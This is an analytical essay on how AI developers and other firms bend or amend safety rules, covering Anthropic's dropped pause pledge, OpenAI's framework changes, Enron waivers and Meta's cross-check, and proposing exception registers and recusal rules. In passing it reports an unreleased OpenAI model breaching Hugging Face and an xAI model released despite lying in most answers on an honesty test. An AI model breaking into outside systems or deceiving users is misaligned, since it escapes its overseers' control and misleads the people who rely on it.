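A company can abandon a rule under pressure without favouring anyone. Kydland and Prescott gave the classic explanation in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which studied governments. They showed that even a government that wants the best for society and understands the effects of its policies can abandon its own best plan if it is free to choose again later.

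One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government therefore announces that it won't build dams there. But once houses exist, dams become the better choice. People foresee this and build houses anyway, so the government ends up paying for dams. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the whole expense.

The government's calculation changes between planning and acting. When it plans, it counts the effect its later policy will have on people's earlier choices. By the time it acts, people have already made those choices, so it no longer counts that effect. Patents work the same way. The promise of protection encourages invention, but once the invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it.

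The problem arises even without short-sightedness or a conflict of interest. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, pointed out that the surprise was finding it in a society of identical households, since complaints about a greedy despot are easy to understand. In the model above, w is 0 throughout.

A pledge to pause AI development has a similar structure. Much of its benefit comes early, when it pushes staff to build safeguards in time and encourages rivals to make their own pledges. By the time the company has to stop, it has already had those benefits, but the losses from pausing are still to come.

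### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

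In its place, Anthropic made narrower promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can do so.

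Neither promise covers a competitor that is close behind and careless, which is probably the case people worried about racing have in mind. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it would have that freedom without any policy.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it could not convince outsiders that a model was dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report on the security of model weights, which described the highest standard as "currently not possible". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

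These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. Anthropic contends that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. The argument is reasonable, but any company could use it to justify almost any retreat. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because of pressure it expected, before it had to choose whether to keep it.

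Kydland and Prescott's account explains part of this. Anthropic judged that the early benefits had largely arrived, since the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also bet that governments would act by the time the hardest requirements applied, and they moved more slowly than it had hoped. A plan that fails because governments act too slowly isn't quite the same as one that was bound to fail from the start.

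Some evidence suggests that the old pledge also put pressure on the company's judgement. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the first policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but he was describing the temptation to understate R, which came from the commercial cost of a pause, with no insider involved.

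In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. These are serious criticisms of Anthropic's reliability, but not accusations of favouritism. The change applied to all of the company's future models, and nobody has shown that a particular friend, investor or executive got special treatment from it.

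### OpenAI plans for a rival's release

OpenAI prepared for the same problem with an escape clause in its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it lower its requirements after a rival's risky release. It also promised to "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

The conditions suggest OpenAI reasoned that if the public already faces a danger from someone else's model, a stricter standard at OpenAI would burden the company heavily and protect the public only a little. This is marginal risk analysis again, with a disclosure requirement added.

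Some critics objected to the clause. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who said it showed that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone". He said competitive pressure really governs its decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk non-profit, said that the "race to the bottom" was speeding up.

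I think Marcus is right about the motive but too harsh on the drafting. A company that expects to give way under pressure does better to say so in advance, with conditions people can hold it to, than to promise firmness and quietly retreat. The weakness is that OpenAI's own management decides whether the conditions are met. If several developers adopted similar clauses, one careless release could also lower the standard at all of them.

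The clause may not survive OpenAI's rewrite of the framework. The rewrite came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI described the tighter measures as part of a broader shift and not solely a response to the breach. OpenAI wrote in November that it had since paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Events outside the company's plans can therefore raise a decider's estimate of R as well as B.

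### The Pentagon presses Anthropic

In early 2026 the pressure on Anthropic came from a customer, the US Defense Department. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department responded by cutting its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and labelling the company a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

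Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. The company said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Critics replied that its agreement allowed a broad range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens.

In this case Anthropic kept to its rule, although giving way would have let it keep a customer and avoid a damaging label. It also benefited somewhat from refusing, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. But the department could turn to another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal may have had little effect on what the military can do with AI. That depends on how tightly OpenAI's agreement limits the uses Anthropic refused, which is disputed.

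Anthropic dropped its pause pledge during this dispute, but there is little evidence that the two are connected. The pledge concerned when to stop building models, while the department objected to limits on how it could use them. If Anthropic had wanted to placate the department, it would have changed those limits first. Anthropic also didn't mention the dispute in its announcement of the new policy.

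### A checklist

Five questions help to separate the two causes when someone has bent a rule.

| Question | Answer that suggests favouritism | Answer that suggests outside pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gains? | A person or partner with a tie to the deciders | The company as a whole |
| One case or all? | One request passes while similar ones fail | The change covers every team, model or customer |
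| Public or hidden? | Only a small circle knows | The company publishes the change and its reasons |
| What event did it follow? | A request, a meeting or an investment | A rival's launch, a government demand or a shift in the market |
| Would a stranger have got it? | No | Yes |

The question about the stranger matters most because it is closest to the definition of favouritism. It is also the hardest to answer, since somebody has to find a comparable stranger. Past refusals are the best place to look. If there are none, the company can remove the names from the file and ask a second reviewer to decide the case afresh.

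Even a fair decision-maker may treat a stranger differently because she knows less about him. When a former colleague asks for early access, for example, she may know from experience that he runs a careful laboratory. That is a legitimate reason to approve his request, provided that a stranger gets the chance to supply equivalent evidence and gets the same answer if he does.

The other questions can mislead on their own. Gallagher describes an example from xAI. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding.

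The xAI case looks like a commercial decision to read a new rule very narrowly, which is still bad, rather than a favour to an insider. Only one model benefited, which on the checklist suggests favouritism, but the obvious gain went to xAI itself, which got a product out, and there is no sign that a manager was helping a friend. Secrecy is also an uncertain sign of favouritism, since a company may hide an honest response to a competitor to protect its plans, and a sufficiently powerful executive may not bother to hide a favour.

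### When both causes are present

An investor who is also a customer brings a private tie and a real commercial reason to the same request. Suppose such an investor wants early access to a model. Its business makes the deal worth 4 to the company, and the risk is still 5. The investor stands to gain 8, and the decider gives that gain a weight of 0.25. The sum is 4 − 5 + (0.25 × 8) = 1, so the request passes.

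Without the tie, the sum would be −1. It would also be −1 if the investor kept its tie but brought less business, so that B fell to 2. Both causes were necessary, so neither can be singled out as the real one. The company should instead compare the investor with a customer of the same size that owns no shares. That customer would have been refused, so the company should handle the case as favouritism, however good the commercial reason sounds.

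Executives who own shares gain from whatever benefits the company. If every such gain counted as b, almost nobody at the top of a company would be fit to decide anything. A workable rule is to count gains that all shareholders get in proportion to their holdings as part of B, and to count as b only what an insider gets beyond that. Executives would still be biased towards launching, but that bias affects every launch and doesn't favour one insider over another.

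A decider can also use rivalry as a pretext for favouritism. In the first example, B was 2 and favouritism supplied the rest. If the decider writes in the file that a competitor's launch has raised B to 6, the recorded sum becomes 6 − 5 = 1 and the favouritism no longer appears in it. An investigator can check whether the launch came before the request, and whether anyone without a tie to the insider estimated the lost business. The investigator can also check whether other teams got the same relief, since a real threat would have given the company a reason to help them all.

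Rivalry can also make true favouritism worse. A race makes being early more valuable to individual teams and partners as much as to the company, and Prendergast and Topel's result implies that people distort their decisions more when those they like have more at stake.

Finally, outside pressure can itself cause favouritism. Garicano, Palacios and Prendergast (2001), in *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, studied Spanish football referees. In close matches, the referees shortened the game when the home team was ahead and lengthened it when the home team was behind. They showed no such bias in other matches. The size and composition of the crowd affected the bias, so the researchers concluded that the referees wanted to satisfy the crowd.

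A government can put pressure on a developer as a crowd does on a referee. The Pentagon's influence over Anthropic came from its power to punish the company, and a stranger with the same power would have had the same influence. Had Anthropic given in, though, the answers to the first two questions on the checklist would have suggested favouritism, because a single customer would have gained an exemption that others lacked. The referee example also suggests where to look for bias of either kind. A model that falls just short of a danger threshold deserves more attention than one nowhere near it, because a small distortion can change the result in a close case.

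### Why audit and recusal work against only one of them

Recusal, in which a person with a stake withdraws from the decision, reduces w to 0. In the first example, the new decider gets 2 − 5 = −3 and refuses. An audit deters favouritism by adding the risk of a penalty. The favour passed by a margin of only 1, so a one-in-four chance of the decider losing 5, an expected loss of 1.25, would be enough to stop it.

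Neither remedy is foolproof. In an earlier version of their paper, Prendergast and Topel (1993) warned that monitoring supervisors directly can create "yes men", who report whatever their superiors already think. Their later article cites a survey of grievance procedures at 128 organisations, almost half of which never overturned a supervisor's decision during the period studied. Those supervisors may usually have been right, but reviewers who never overturn a decision do little to deter favouritism.

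Recusal does not change the decision when the pressure comes from outside, because the decider already has a w of 0 and a replacement who looks at the same market also gets 6 − 5 = 1. Anthropic's version 3.0 involved both problems. It barred anyone with a financial interest in the company, or a close personal relationship with someone there, from reviewing its risk reports. This rule is a sensible protection against favouritism, but it could not have prevented the same document from removing the pause pledge.

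An audit can also help settle what a rule requires, as long as the rule remains in force. Gallagher describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that its framework was ambiguous about whether that rating alone required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. Two outside critics concluded that the wording was clear. An independent auditor could have settled the question before the launch, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

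A company that dislikes an audit finding can amend the rule so that the next audit is clean. Gallagher makes this point about the separate compliance document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy California law. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the document, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

Relieving outside pressure requires changing what rivals do. In the illustration, a company gets 2 − 5 = −3 if it launches while its rival holds back, and 6 − 5 = 1 if it launches after its rival. Neither wants to go first, so both will wait as long as each trusts the other to wait. An agreement that each side could verify might be enough. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has this form, though Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are being careful.

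If the gain from being first rises from 2 to 7, trust isn't enough, because each company will launch regardless of what the other does (7 − 5 = 2). An agreement then needs a penalty greater than 2 for whoever breaks it, which in practice probably means a law. Tegmark told Axios that the companies had brought the race on themselves by stalling regulation for years, when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

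Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The statutes in California and New York require much less than that, so a company under pressure can still lower its own standard and then comply with it.

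## Writing a procedure for exceptions and amendments

A company that allows exceptions to its safety rules needs a procedure for granting them. A good procedure requires anyone who wants a favour to ask for it in writing and leaves a record that other people can check, though it cannot make a biased decider fair. The record should include refusals, because otherwise nobody can tell how the company treats people without connections.

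A written procedure can still fail. Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, had one for its ethics code, and Meta had one for the content rules on Facebook and Instagram. Neither case concerns AI safety, but both procedures failed at steps that an AI developer would also have to design.

### How Enron and Meta handled exceptions

Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting personally from a company that did business with Enron. The chief executive could waive this rule if he found that the arrangement would not harm Enron's interests. The board approved three such waivers for Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, between June 1999 and October 2000, according to *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The waivers allowed him to set up and run investment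 funds that traded with Enron, which put him on both sides of the negotiations. The subcommittee found that the funds made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

Enron's procedure let Kenneth Lay, the chief executive, grant the waivers alone, but he asked the board to ratify them. The idea of asking the board may have come from the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, where one specialist had written "Conflicts galore" about the plan. The board ratified the first waiver in a one-hour teleconference that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. Most of the directors the subcommittee later interviewed defended the decision, saying Enron had controls to keep the deals fair.

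Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules, so even 99 per cent accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) explains that the company built cross-check to avoid taking down posts that broke no rule. If Meta flagged a post by someone on a cross-check list, the post stayed up until a further human review, while most other people's flagged posts came down at once.

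In 2021, the Wall Street Journal used documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen to reveal the scale of Meta's cross-check program, as Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program* recounts. The program's lists covered millions of accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its content decisions. In December 2022 the Board concluded that cross-check seemed to serve business concerns more directly than the human rights commitments Meta had cited. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, long enough for a harmful post to spread. Meta also did not show the Board that it tracked whether the extra review made decisions more accurate.

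Cross-check is only partly a case of insider favouritism. The business partners on the lists were insiders, but many of the politicians and celebrities probably had no tie to the people making the decisions. Of the Board's 32 recommendations, Meta agreed to implement 11 fully and 15 in part, refused five, and was still assessing one. Its reasons for refusing are useful to anyone writing a similar procedure, because AI developers are likely to raise the same objections.

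### Making the request

The procedure should state who may request an exception. If only senior managers can, exceptions become a perk of rank, but if everybody can, reviewers may have too many requests to read any of them properly. A reasonable compromise is to let any team ask if the person responsible for the work signs the request. An outside partner would need an employee to sign for it, and executives who want an exception for themselves would fill in the same form as everyone else.

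A request for an exception should name each person who will benefit, and the exception should cover nobody else. The marketing document for Fastow's second fund listed two of his subordinates as principals, although neither had a waiver. No director asked to see the document, and one who received a copy in the post threw it away unread.

People without connections also need a way to request exceptions. The Oversight Board wanted Meta to publish its criteria and let users apply for a place on the lists. Meta refused to take applications, arguing that people would try to game the system and that handling them would divert staff. This objection is serious for a company with as many users as Meta, but weaker for an AI developer choosing a few dozen outside testers, which could publish the qualifications it wants and vet the applicants.

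The next choice is whether to have a closed list of grounds. Four would probably cover most legitimate requests:

- a safety test that the rule would prevent, such as a test on a guardrail-free model;
- an emergency, such as an intruder in the company's systems;
- a legal duty that conflicts with the rule;
- a substitute safeguard that protects at least as well as the rule does.

A launch date, the value of a contract and the seniority of the person asking would not be grounds for an exception. Neither would a rival's release, because it affects every team. If a rival's release justifies a looser rule at all, the company should amend the rule for everyone.

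The people who write a closed list cannot foresee every good reason for an exception, especially when the models change so fast. But an open standard allows almost anything. Enron's test, whether an arrangement would harm the company's interests, allowed its finance chief to negotiate against his own employer. If a good reason is missing from the list, the board can add it for all future requests. The substitute safeguard is the ground most open to abuse, because an inventive manager can describe nearly anything as equivalent protection. Somebody who does not report to that manager should judge whether the protection is equivalent.

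Some rules should allow no exceptions, or only emergency ones. Meta's "technical corrections" automatically exempt certain accounts from enforcement of certain rules. Meta uses them, for example, for reputable publishers whose frequent posting its spam filter mistakes for spam. The Oversight Board recommended that these exemptions never apply to severe violations, and Meta agreed to keep working towards that for the most severe ones. For an AI developer, one rule of this kind might be that nobody takes a copy of unreleased weights out of the company's secure systems.

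The evidence should be on file before anyone decides. Some Enron directors said they had moved quickly on the first waiver partly because an outside accounting firm had judged the deal fair, but the firm delivered that opinion about two months after the waiver, when the deal was complete. A request for an exception to an AI developer's safety rules should include at least the rule, what would happen without the exception, any ties between the people who would benefit and the people deciding, and a risk estimate from someone outside the requester's team. The company should keep that estimate as its author wrote it. Google's dispute over Bard was hard to resolve partly because the person in charge had edited the reviewers' document.

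More evidence leads to better decisions, but a forty-page form encourages people to skip the procedure. The amount of evidence required should depend on how much damage the exception could do. One page may be enough for a request to extend a tester's access by two days, but a request to give an outsider a model without guardrails deserves a full analysis.

### Making the decision

Staff who work on a model understand a request for an exception best and can answer it fastest, but they may also work for the person asking. Directors are further from that pressure but know less about the model. Many companies assign the decision according to the rank of the person involved. *Transparency & Authenticity*, part of one company's code of conduct, lets the chief compliance officer waive violations by ordinary staff and reserves those by directors and executives for the board or its audit committee.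 An AI developer could do the same, and also send the board's safety committee any request that would benefit an investor or commercial partner. Anyone with a stake in the outcome would have to stay out of the decision.

An exception that needs two approvers takes longer to grant, but two people are harder to win over than one. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta involve more than one employee, from different teams, whenever it added someone to a cross-check list. Meta classed its answer as "Implementing in Part" but did not agree to involve a second employee, arguing that this would take staff away from urgent cases. It offered training, quality checks and yearly audits instead. It also disclosed that its legal and partnerships teams assessed eligibility for three of the six lists, so some of the employees choosing who got gentler treatment probably also managed Meta's relationships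 with the people on those lists. A developer that handles a few exceptions a week would find it much easier than Meta to add a second approver.

Enron's teleconference shows that senior approval can be careless. The directors had received the papers by fax three days before the call, and the finance committee had not reviewed the plan, contrary to the board's usual practice. A procedure can require such a review and a separate discussion of each exception. It cannot force directors to ask good questions, although minutes that record their questions would at least show whether they asked any.

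#### Emergencies

Sometimes an exception is needed too urgently for the usual review. If an intruder is copying files at night, a security engineer may immediately need access that normally takes two days to approve. The company could let two people on call, one from safety and one from security, grant an exception for up to 72 hours. The people who usually decide would then confirm or end it, and it would lapse if they did neither.

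Reviewing an exception after it takes effect is much weaker than reviewing it beforehand, because reviewers cannot make a partner forget what it saw or retrieve copied weights. Emergency approval should therefore cover only staff responding to a danger, never a partner's access. A commercial deadline should not count as an emergency. Enron's board approved the first waiver two days before a reporting period ended, and a former chairman of its audit committee testified that the company did not want to reach that date with an unprotected investment on its books.

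#### Safeguards and expiry

An exception removes some protection, so the people deciding whether to grant it should ask what will replace that protection. A standard set of safeguards is quicker to apply and easier to audit, but safeguards designed for the case may fit the risk better. A company could start from a standard set and require a written reason for leaving anything out.

Enron's controls failed largely because people assumed somebody else was applying them. The first request specified no controls. By the third request, the board understood that three executives, including Fastow's boss, Jeffrey Skilling, would approve every deal with the funds. Skilling testified that he had known of no such duty, although the minutes list him as attending the meeting where Fastow described it. The Powers Report, by a special committee of Enron's board, found that some deals closed before the paperwork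 was complete and others lacked the required signatures. In at least 13 instances, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow.

The company should name one person responsible for each safeguard, have that person accept the task in writing, and check that the safeguard works before the exception begins. If an exception requires the company to log everything a partner does with a model, an engineer should test the logging before the partner gets a password.

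Every exception also needs an end date. Short periods mean more renewals and paperwork, but long ones can make a temporary favour permanent. Meta told the Oversight Board that it reviewed most cross-check listings every year, but reviewed a small group, mainly former officials and other civic figures, only every three years. For an unreleased AI model, even one year is too long, because the company will probably have released or replaced the model by then. Two to four weeks seems more sensible, with access ending automatically unless the deciders approve a new request.

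Each renewal of an exception should require fresh evidence. Enron's directors treated the second fund as a follow-on to the first, and approved the third with even less debate. If a team keeps needing the same exception for a legitimate reason, the rule may be wrong, and the company should consider amending it.

### A completed register entry

The exception register should contain every request, including refused and withdrawn ones. It should also contain every decision that a rule does not apply. Otherwise, anyone who expects a refusal can ask a friendly lawyer for a narrow reading of the rule and stay off the register. Mira Murati's testimony about the launch that Sam Altman said was exempt concerned this kind of reading.

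Someone outside the product teams should keep the register, and nobody should be able to delete an entry. Letting all staff read it would help them spot missing exceptions, though the company would have to hide some security details. In the invented entry below, a vice-president has asked to give a partner early access to a model.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Number and date | 2027-014, received 1 March 2027 |
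| Asked by | Vice-president for partnerships |
| Who benefits | Halden Robotics, a customer that owns 2 per cent of the company |
| Declared ties | The vice-president's bonus depends partly on Halden renewing its contract. The chief executive owns Halden shares |
| Rule | No outside access to a new model until the company has finished its dangerous-capability assessment, due on 29 March |
| Request | Access for 40 Halden engineers from 8 March |
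| Ground claimed | Safety test of how the model controls factory robots |
| Evidence | Halden's test plan, the assessment results so far, and the safety team's advice in full. The team considers the test useful but says that it needs five people |
| Similar requests | 2026-031: a university laboratory with no ties got access for four testers for 14 days. 2026-040: a customer with no shares wanted to prepare a product launch, and the company refused |
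| Decision | 5 March: granted for five named testers. Refused for the other 35, who would have prepared a product, which is not an admissible ground |
| Decided by | Two independent directors on the safety committee. The chief executive and the vice-president took no part |
| Safeguards | Testers work on the company's machines, with the model's refusal training and filters in place. A named security engineer tests the log before access begins and reads it daily |
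| Expiry | 22 March, automatic. Any renewal needs a new request |
| Board notice | The register's keeper sent the entry to the whole board on 5 March |
| Publication | In the next quarterly summary. Halden's name follows once the model is public |
| Result | Access ended on 22 March. The testers reported two faults, and the log contained no use outside the plan |

The row on similar requests is the most important. Halden got almost the same terms as a laboratory with no ties to the company, and Halden's 35 other engineers got the same refusal as a customer without shares. If the company had approved all 40 engineers, a reader could have seen the difference in treatment within a minute. The entry still relies on honest declarations, since a vice-president who conceals his bonus arrangement will look like any other applicant.

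### Telling the board and the public

A board that gets a report of every exception immediately may soon stop reading the reports, but one that gets only a yearly list will learn of a bad exception too late. Enron's audit committee reviewed Fastow's deals once a year. At the first review, it received a single sheet that described eight transactions in ten words or less each, and it spent 15 to 30 minutes on them. The members never asked for the approval forms, which were typically only a few pages long.

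It would be better for the person who keeps the register of exceptions to tell the board immediately about any exception that benefits an executive, an investor or a partner, and to send it the full register every quarter. Both should go directly to the board, so that it doesn't depend on executives for this information. OpenAI's former directors reportedly learned from other sources that what the chief executive had told them about safety approvals was wrong or incomplete.

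Whether to publish exceptions is harder to settle, because publication lets outsiders check whether the company treats its friends like everyone else but can also create risks. Meta refused to publicly mark the accounts on its cross-check lists, partly because it thought this would make them targets for attackers. A public notice that a small partner has a model without guardrails could also attract thieves. This is a good reason to delay publishing the partner's name, but not to withhold the number of exceptions, the grounds for them or how many went to partners.

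Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to state whether they have a code of ethics for their senior financial officers, and to promptly disclose any change to the code or waiver from it. Enron's waivers had prompted the New York Stock Exchange to propose reforms, and Congress adopted a modified version, according to FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley*.

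In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, extended the duty to disclose waivers of ethics codes to cover chief executives. A company had to publish the nature of the waiver, the officer's name and the date. It could do so on its website if it had announced that plan beforehand, or in a filing with the SEC within five business days. The stock exchange's rules also cover waivers for directors and other executive officers. These duties apply to codes of business ethics, so a company could set aside an AI safety rule without triggering them.

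#### One waiver in five years

The duty produced very few disclosures. *Placebo Ethics* (Rodrigues and Stegemoller, 2010) examined 200 randomly selected companies and found a single waiver disclosed under section 406 in five years. That could mean executives were behaving well, so Rodrigues and Stegemoller looked for evidence of waivers that companies should have disclosed.

Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers under SOX Recent Scholarship from Rodrigues and Stegemoller* (2010) explains that a separate rule requires companies to list their transactions with executives and other related parties in their annual statements to shareholders. If an executive had a deal that the ethics code prohibited, there should also have been a waiver. Rodrigues and Stegemoller found 33 instances in which a company appeared to have broken the law. In another 70, the company had complied by weakening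 its code so much that it no longer prohibited conflicts like those at Enron.

They also counted every section 406 waiver filed with the SEC in the six years after the Act and found 36. The count excludes waivers that companies posted only on their websites, which was the usual method according to Compliance Week's *Ethics Waivers Rare Most Posted on Corporate Web Sites*. Share prices mostly did not react to the 36, which suggests that companies were disclosing harmless waivers and withholding the others.

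Langevoort (2010), in *Placebo Statutes?*, traced much of the failure to the SEC's definition of a waiver as approval of a "material departure" from the code, or failure to act on one that an executive officer knew about. Many codes allow a conflict of interest if independent directors approve it as fair. An American Bar Association committee argued that a company that approves a conflict this way has followed its code and so has not granted a waiver. The SEC did not object, and Langevoort suspects that this reading then spread quickly among securities lawyers. Two Enron directors had defended themselves similarly, saying that the board had "applied" the code, although the presentations to the board explicitly requested waivers.

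Langevoort was less critical of companies and their lawyers than Rodrigues and Stegemoller were. He argued that an ethics code need only forbid conflicts that are undisclosed or unfair, so approving a fair one is no scandal. He also doubted that a stricter rule would have exposed the worst deals, because people who are hiding something rarely disclose it accurately. He still saw some value in disclosure duties, because they make concealment punishable.

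Both sides agreed that section 406 had achieved little. Rodrigues and Stegemoller proposed replacing it with a duty to disclose immediately any transaction between a company and its top executives, whatever the company's own code allowed. The same approach would suit AI developers well. A developer could keep a register of every outsider who receives an unreleased model and every launch without a full assessment, whether or not anyone thinks the rules required an exception. People could still hide an event, but they could no longer keep it off the register by defining "exception" narrowly.

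### Amending a rule

If exceptions become hard to get and embarrassing to publish, the people who want them will try to change the rule instead. Rodrigues warned in *From Loyalty to Conflict* that the waiver law may have encouraged companies to weaken their codes so that they had fewer waivers to report. The procedure for amendments should therefore be at least as strict as the one for exceptions.

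An amendment that loosens a rule should take effect only after a delay, perhaps 30 days from publication, so that staff and outsiders have time to object before anybody benefits. The old rule may block useful safety work during the delay, but a team in that position can ask for an exception. Amendments that tighten a rule can take effect at once. If an amendment does both, the company should delay the looser parts. OpenAI's promise to publish changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* within 30 days is useful, but it does not give outsiders time to object before a change takes effect.

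A company could amend its safety rules at any time but keep every model already in assessment under the old ones, so that a pending model does not benefit from a loosened rule. This is more practical than forbidding any loosening while a model that would benefit is awaiting release. Large developers almost always have a model awaiting release, so a strict ban could stop them from ever correcting a bad rule. The company would have to define when assessment begins, for example with the first automated test, and record that date. Otherwise a manager could delay the official start until the new rules were in force.

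Under this rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the earlier wording or receive a recorded exception. That would have shown whether the model needed the change. It might also have delayed the launch over a type of theft that the company never meant the standard to cover. For rules about catastrophic risks, the extra trust is probably worth an occasional delay of that kind.

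The company should also publish the old and new texts side by side, with a reason for each substantive change and the names of any pending models it would help. A summary is easier to read, but it lets its author decide which changes are minor. The company should publish official interpretations in the same way, because a memo that redefines "large-scale internal deployment" can change a rule as much as new wording would.

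### What AI developers publish now

Developers publish far more about amendments than about exceptions. Among the companies discussed so far, Anthropic provides the most detail, and its public changelog gives version numbers, dates and explanations. OpenAI has promised to give reasons when it changes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Google DeepMind numbers the versions of its framework.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. They found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. They noted that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat when a company publishes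 no changelog and gives no reasons. The scores cover only written commitments, so a developer may do better or worse in practice.

No developer appears to publish a register of the exceptions it grants, so outsiders cannot tell, for instance, how often, if ever, Google DeepMind has used its exception for trusted testers.

The lack of a clear definition of an exception could also matter in court. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A developer might argue that it did not violate a rule because the right manager approved the departure, much as securities lawyers argued that an approval was not a waiver. That argument would be harder to make if the framework stated who may grant exceptions and on what grounds, and treated any departure missing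 from the register as a violation.

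## Keeping people with a stake out of the decision

In the Halden Robotics example, the chief executive held shares in the partner, so two independent directors decided instead. Recusal like this is fairly simple when one executive has one outside investment, but much harder when every senior person at the company gets richer if the next model sells well. AI developers have dealt with that problem in very different ways.

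### From declaring a stake to withdrawing

A company first has to list the kinds of stake that count. The obvious ones are shares, bonuses and investments in customers or suppliers, but the list should also include ties to relatives, partners, close friends and recent employers. The rules should cover the people who write recommendations as well as those who decide, because a biased risk estimate can settle a decision before it reaches the people who make it.

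Financial stakes that depend on a future event are easy to miss. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received stock awards in 2025 that would vest only once the registration for the company's stock market listing took effect, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At the end of that year he held 1,717,000 unvested units, worth about $30 million. Private companies often attach this condition to stock awards, and there is no sign that it influenced a safety decision. If a safety problem had threatened to delay the listing, though, a form listing only the shares he owned would have left out part of his stake.

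People should declare their stakes every year and again before each decision. The yearly form records holdings they might otherwise forget, and the second declaration records any changes since then. The second declaration works best if the person running the meeting names the model and everyone who would benefit, because a director may not know that a fund she invested in owns part of a partner company that would benefit.

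Somebody then has to judge which stakes disqualify. It shouldn't be the person concerned or anyone who reports to them, so independent directors should judge the chief executive's ties. A developer could start from default rules like these:

| Stake | Default rule |
| --- | --- |
| Shares in the developer, on the same terms as other shareholders | Declare and take part, provided that someone without shares must also approve |
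| A bonus or stock award that depends on this launch or its date | Withdraw |
| Shares in a partner, customer or supplier that would benefit | Withdraw, unless the holding is trivial, for example under $10,000 |
| A relative, partner or close friend who made the request or would gain from it | Withdraw |
| A former employer or business associate who would gain | Withdraw if the tie ended less than two years ago; otherwise declare |

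Friendship is the hardest of these to apply, because there are no records of it and people in a small industry tend to know each other. A practical test is whether the decider sees the person socially outside work. This test will exclude some deciders who are only harmless acquaintances, but an unnecessary recusal does little harm at a company with several qualified deciders.

Recusal has to cover more than the vote. A recused executive who briefs the deciders, or talks to one of them about the decision beforehand, is still taking part. If the deciders need information from the executive, they can ask for it in writing and keep the answer on file.

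Recusal may need to cover more than the company in which someone has a stake. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Including other companies' models is sensible, because a harsh evaluation of a rival's model could help OpenAI as much as a lenient evaluation of its own.

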